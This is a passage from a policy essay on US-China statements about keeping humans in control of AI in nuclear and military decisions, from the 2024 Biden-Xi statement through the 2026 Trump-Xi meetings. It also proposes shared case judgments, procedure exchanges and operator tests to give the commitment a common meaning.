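Biden and Xi's statement that they would not give AI control over nuclear weapons required neither country to give up a weapon or a plan. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that nobody feared an imminent handover to AI and called human control "a straightforward proposition" (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). MacCarthy and Schonander go further in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), arguing that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that the two governments negotiated only its timing and context.

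The statement on nuclear weapons still took a long time to agree. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes "a year of grinding diplomacy". If nobody disputed the policy, the delay presumably had other causes. China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan, and agreeing to the statement soon afterwards would have looked like a concession.

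Leaders also have a personal reason to agree on human control of nuclear launches, because no president or party leader wants to lose the state's gravest decision to a machine. A commander whose communications with a munition are jammed has the opposite incentive, since letting the munition choose its own targets may be the only way to keep fighting.

The nuclear case is also simpler to describe. A launch order is a single act that everyone can recognise, while an air campaign involves thousands of approvals, and governments still dispute which weapons count as autonomous. Because a nuclear launch is one rare decision, a rule about it does not have to specify how many seconds of human review are enough.

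That simplicity is a weakness, because the 2024 wording covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch anything. If software had done his job, a human would still have made the final decision, but with much less chance of getting it right. A leader who has ten minutes to decide and only one screen to rely on is in much the same position as the officer who has 20 seconds to check each name.

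So the two governments may agree only on a question that neither found difficult. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) gives the statement more credit, arguing that it reduced fears that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions and, more importantly, proved that agreement on the subject was possible.

#### Its standing after the 2026 meetings

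Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and the accounts of those meetings leave the status of the nuclear statement unclear. Before the May summit in Beijing, SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, said the two sides might discuss it in more detail. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Trump afterwards claimed "a very good understanding" on denuclearisation, while Wang Yi's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. The two governments did confirm that they would hold talks on AI.

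Xi and Trump met again in Washington in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but does not list human control of nuclear weapons.

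The US and Chinese governments used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua, however, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

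The meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the broadest claim so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence".

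Bessent's version would cover a nuclear launch, because that is a major operation. It probably would not cover the munition over the city, because a single drone strike is not major, or the target list, because a human was involved. Xi's version is wider, because it extends to all AI, and vaguer, because it leaves open who controls the AI and how. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

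Neither government appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement, and they may have extended it at Shenzhen. But so far they have two different sentences from Shenzhen, rather than one that both can quote, as they had from Lima.

### What would make a meaning shared

Governments could begin by separately judging the same short case descriptions, like the four above but with more detail, and marking each use as acceptable or unacceptable before comparing answers. The organisers should change one fact at a time, for example by moving the ship's gun from open ocean to a busy strait or restoring the munition's radio link, to find out which fact changes a government's answer.

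A high agreement rate in the results could be misleading. Suppose two governments judge the same 40 cases, each accepts 32 and rejects eight, and they give the same answer in 30. That is 75% agreement, but they would be expected to agree on about 27 cases even if each had chosen its eight rejections at random. The rate is high mostly because both governments accept most cases. They both accept 27 cases, disagree on ten, and both reject only three. For anyone drafting a treaty, those three shared prohibitions are the useful result.

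A government could lie or, perhaps more commonly, send diplomats whose answers its army would ignore. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved to trade and politics. Officers who have approved targets, rather than diplomats, should judge the cases.

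By exchanging procedures, each side could learn things that verdicts can't reveal, such as who may switch a weapon to automatic, what the operator sees, and who can order the weapon to stop. CNAS proposes that experts work out in concrete terms what the nuclear commitment requires, and then take up conventional weapons. It also asks what should happen if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. Chatham House suggests that one government share its assessment of the risks of particular systems and let the other correct it. A Chinese description of "target confirmation" would be a good place to start because it would establish whether a person takes part.

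Secrecy is the main objection to such exchanges. It is a serious concern for abort links and error rates, which an enemy could exploit, but a much weaker one for lines of authority. The Pentagon already publishes which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, and no one has shown that this helped an enemy. Rivals have managed such exchanges before. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals for ships operating close together, and their officers then met every year to review incidents, even during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

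Xiao argues that China and the United States are caught in a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps frighten the other, and that they need to rebuild basic trust and mark out red lines before much else can work. But the two countries agreed on the nuclear statement when trust was low, which suggests that this order is not essential. CNAS notes an American worry that Beijing has a poor record of keeping bilateral promises, such as a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Agreeing in advance on which cases both sides would forbid would also help with this, because it would then be easier to call something a breach.

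Common tests would establish the facts on which many verdicts depend. Two armies could each plant wrong targets in a practice list and report how many their officers caught. They could also measure how long an operator takes to stop a munition after a school bus appears on the screen. They would have to agree on what counts as a wrong target, which is one reason to compare cases before writing tests. Poorer states would need help to take part. Afina found large differences in access to expertise, data and infrastructure. Without help, these states would have to accept standards written by the countries that sell them weapons.

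Armies would still report their own results, and a ministry could pick its best unit or let it practise with the answers. A neutral laboratory could reduce this problem by testing Chinese and American officers on the same unclassified replica of targeting software, much as researchers have already done with Israeli personnel. If one group rejected 90% of the wrong targets and the other 40%, the difference would be worth discussing, whatever either government calls its policy.
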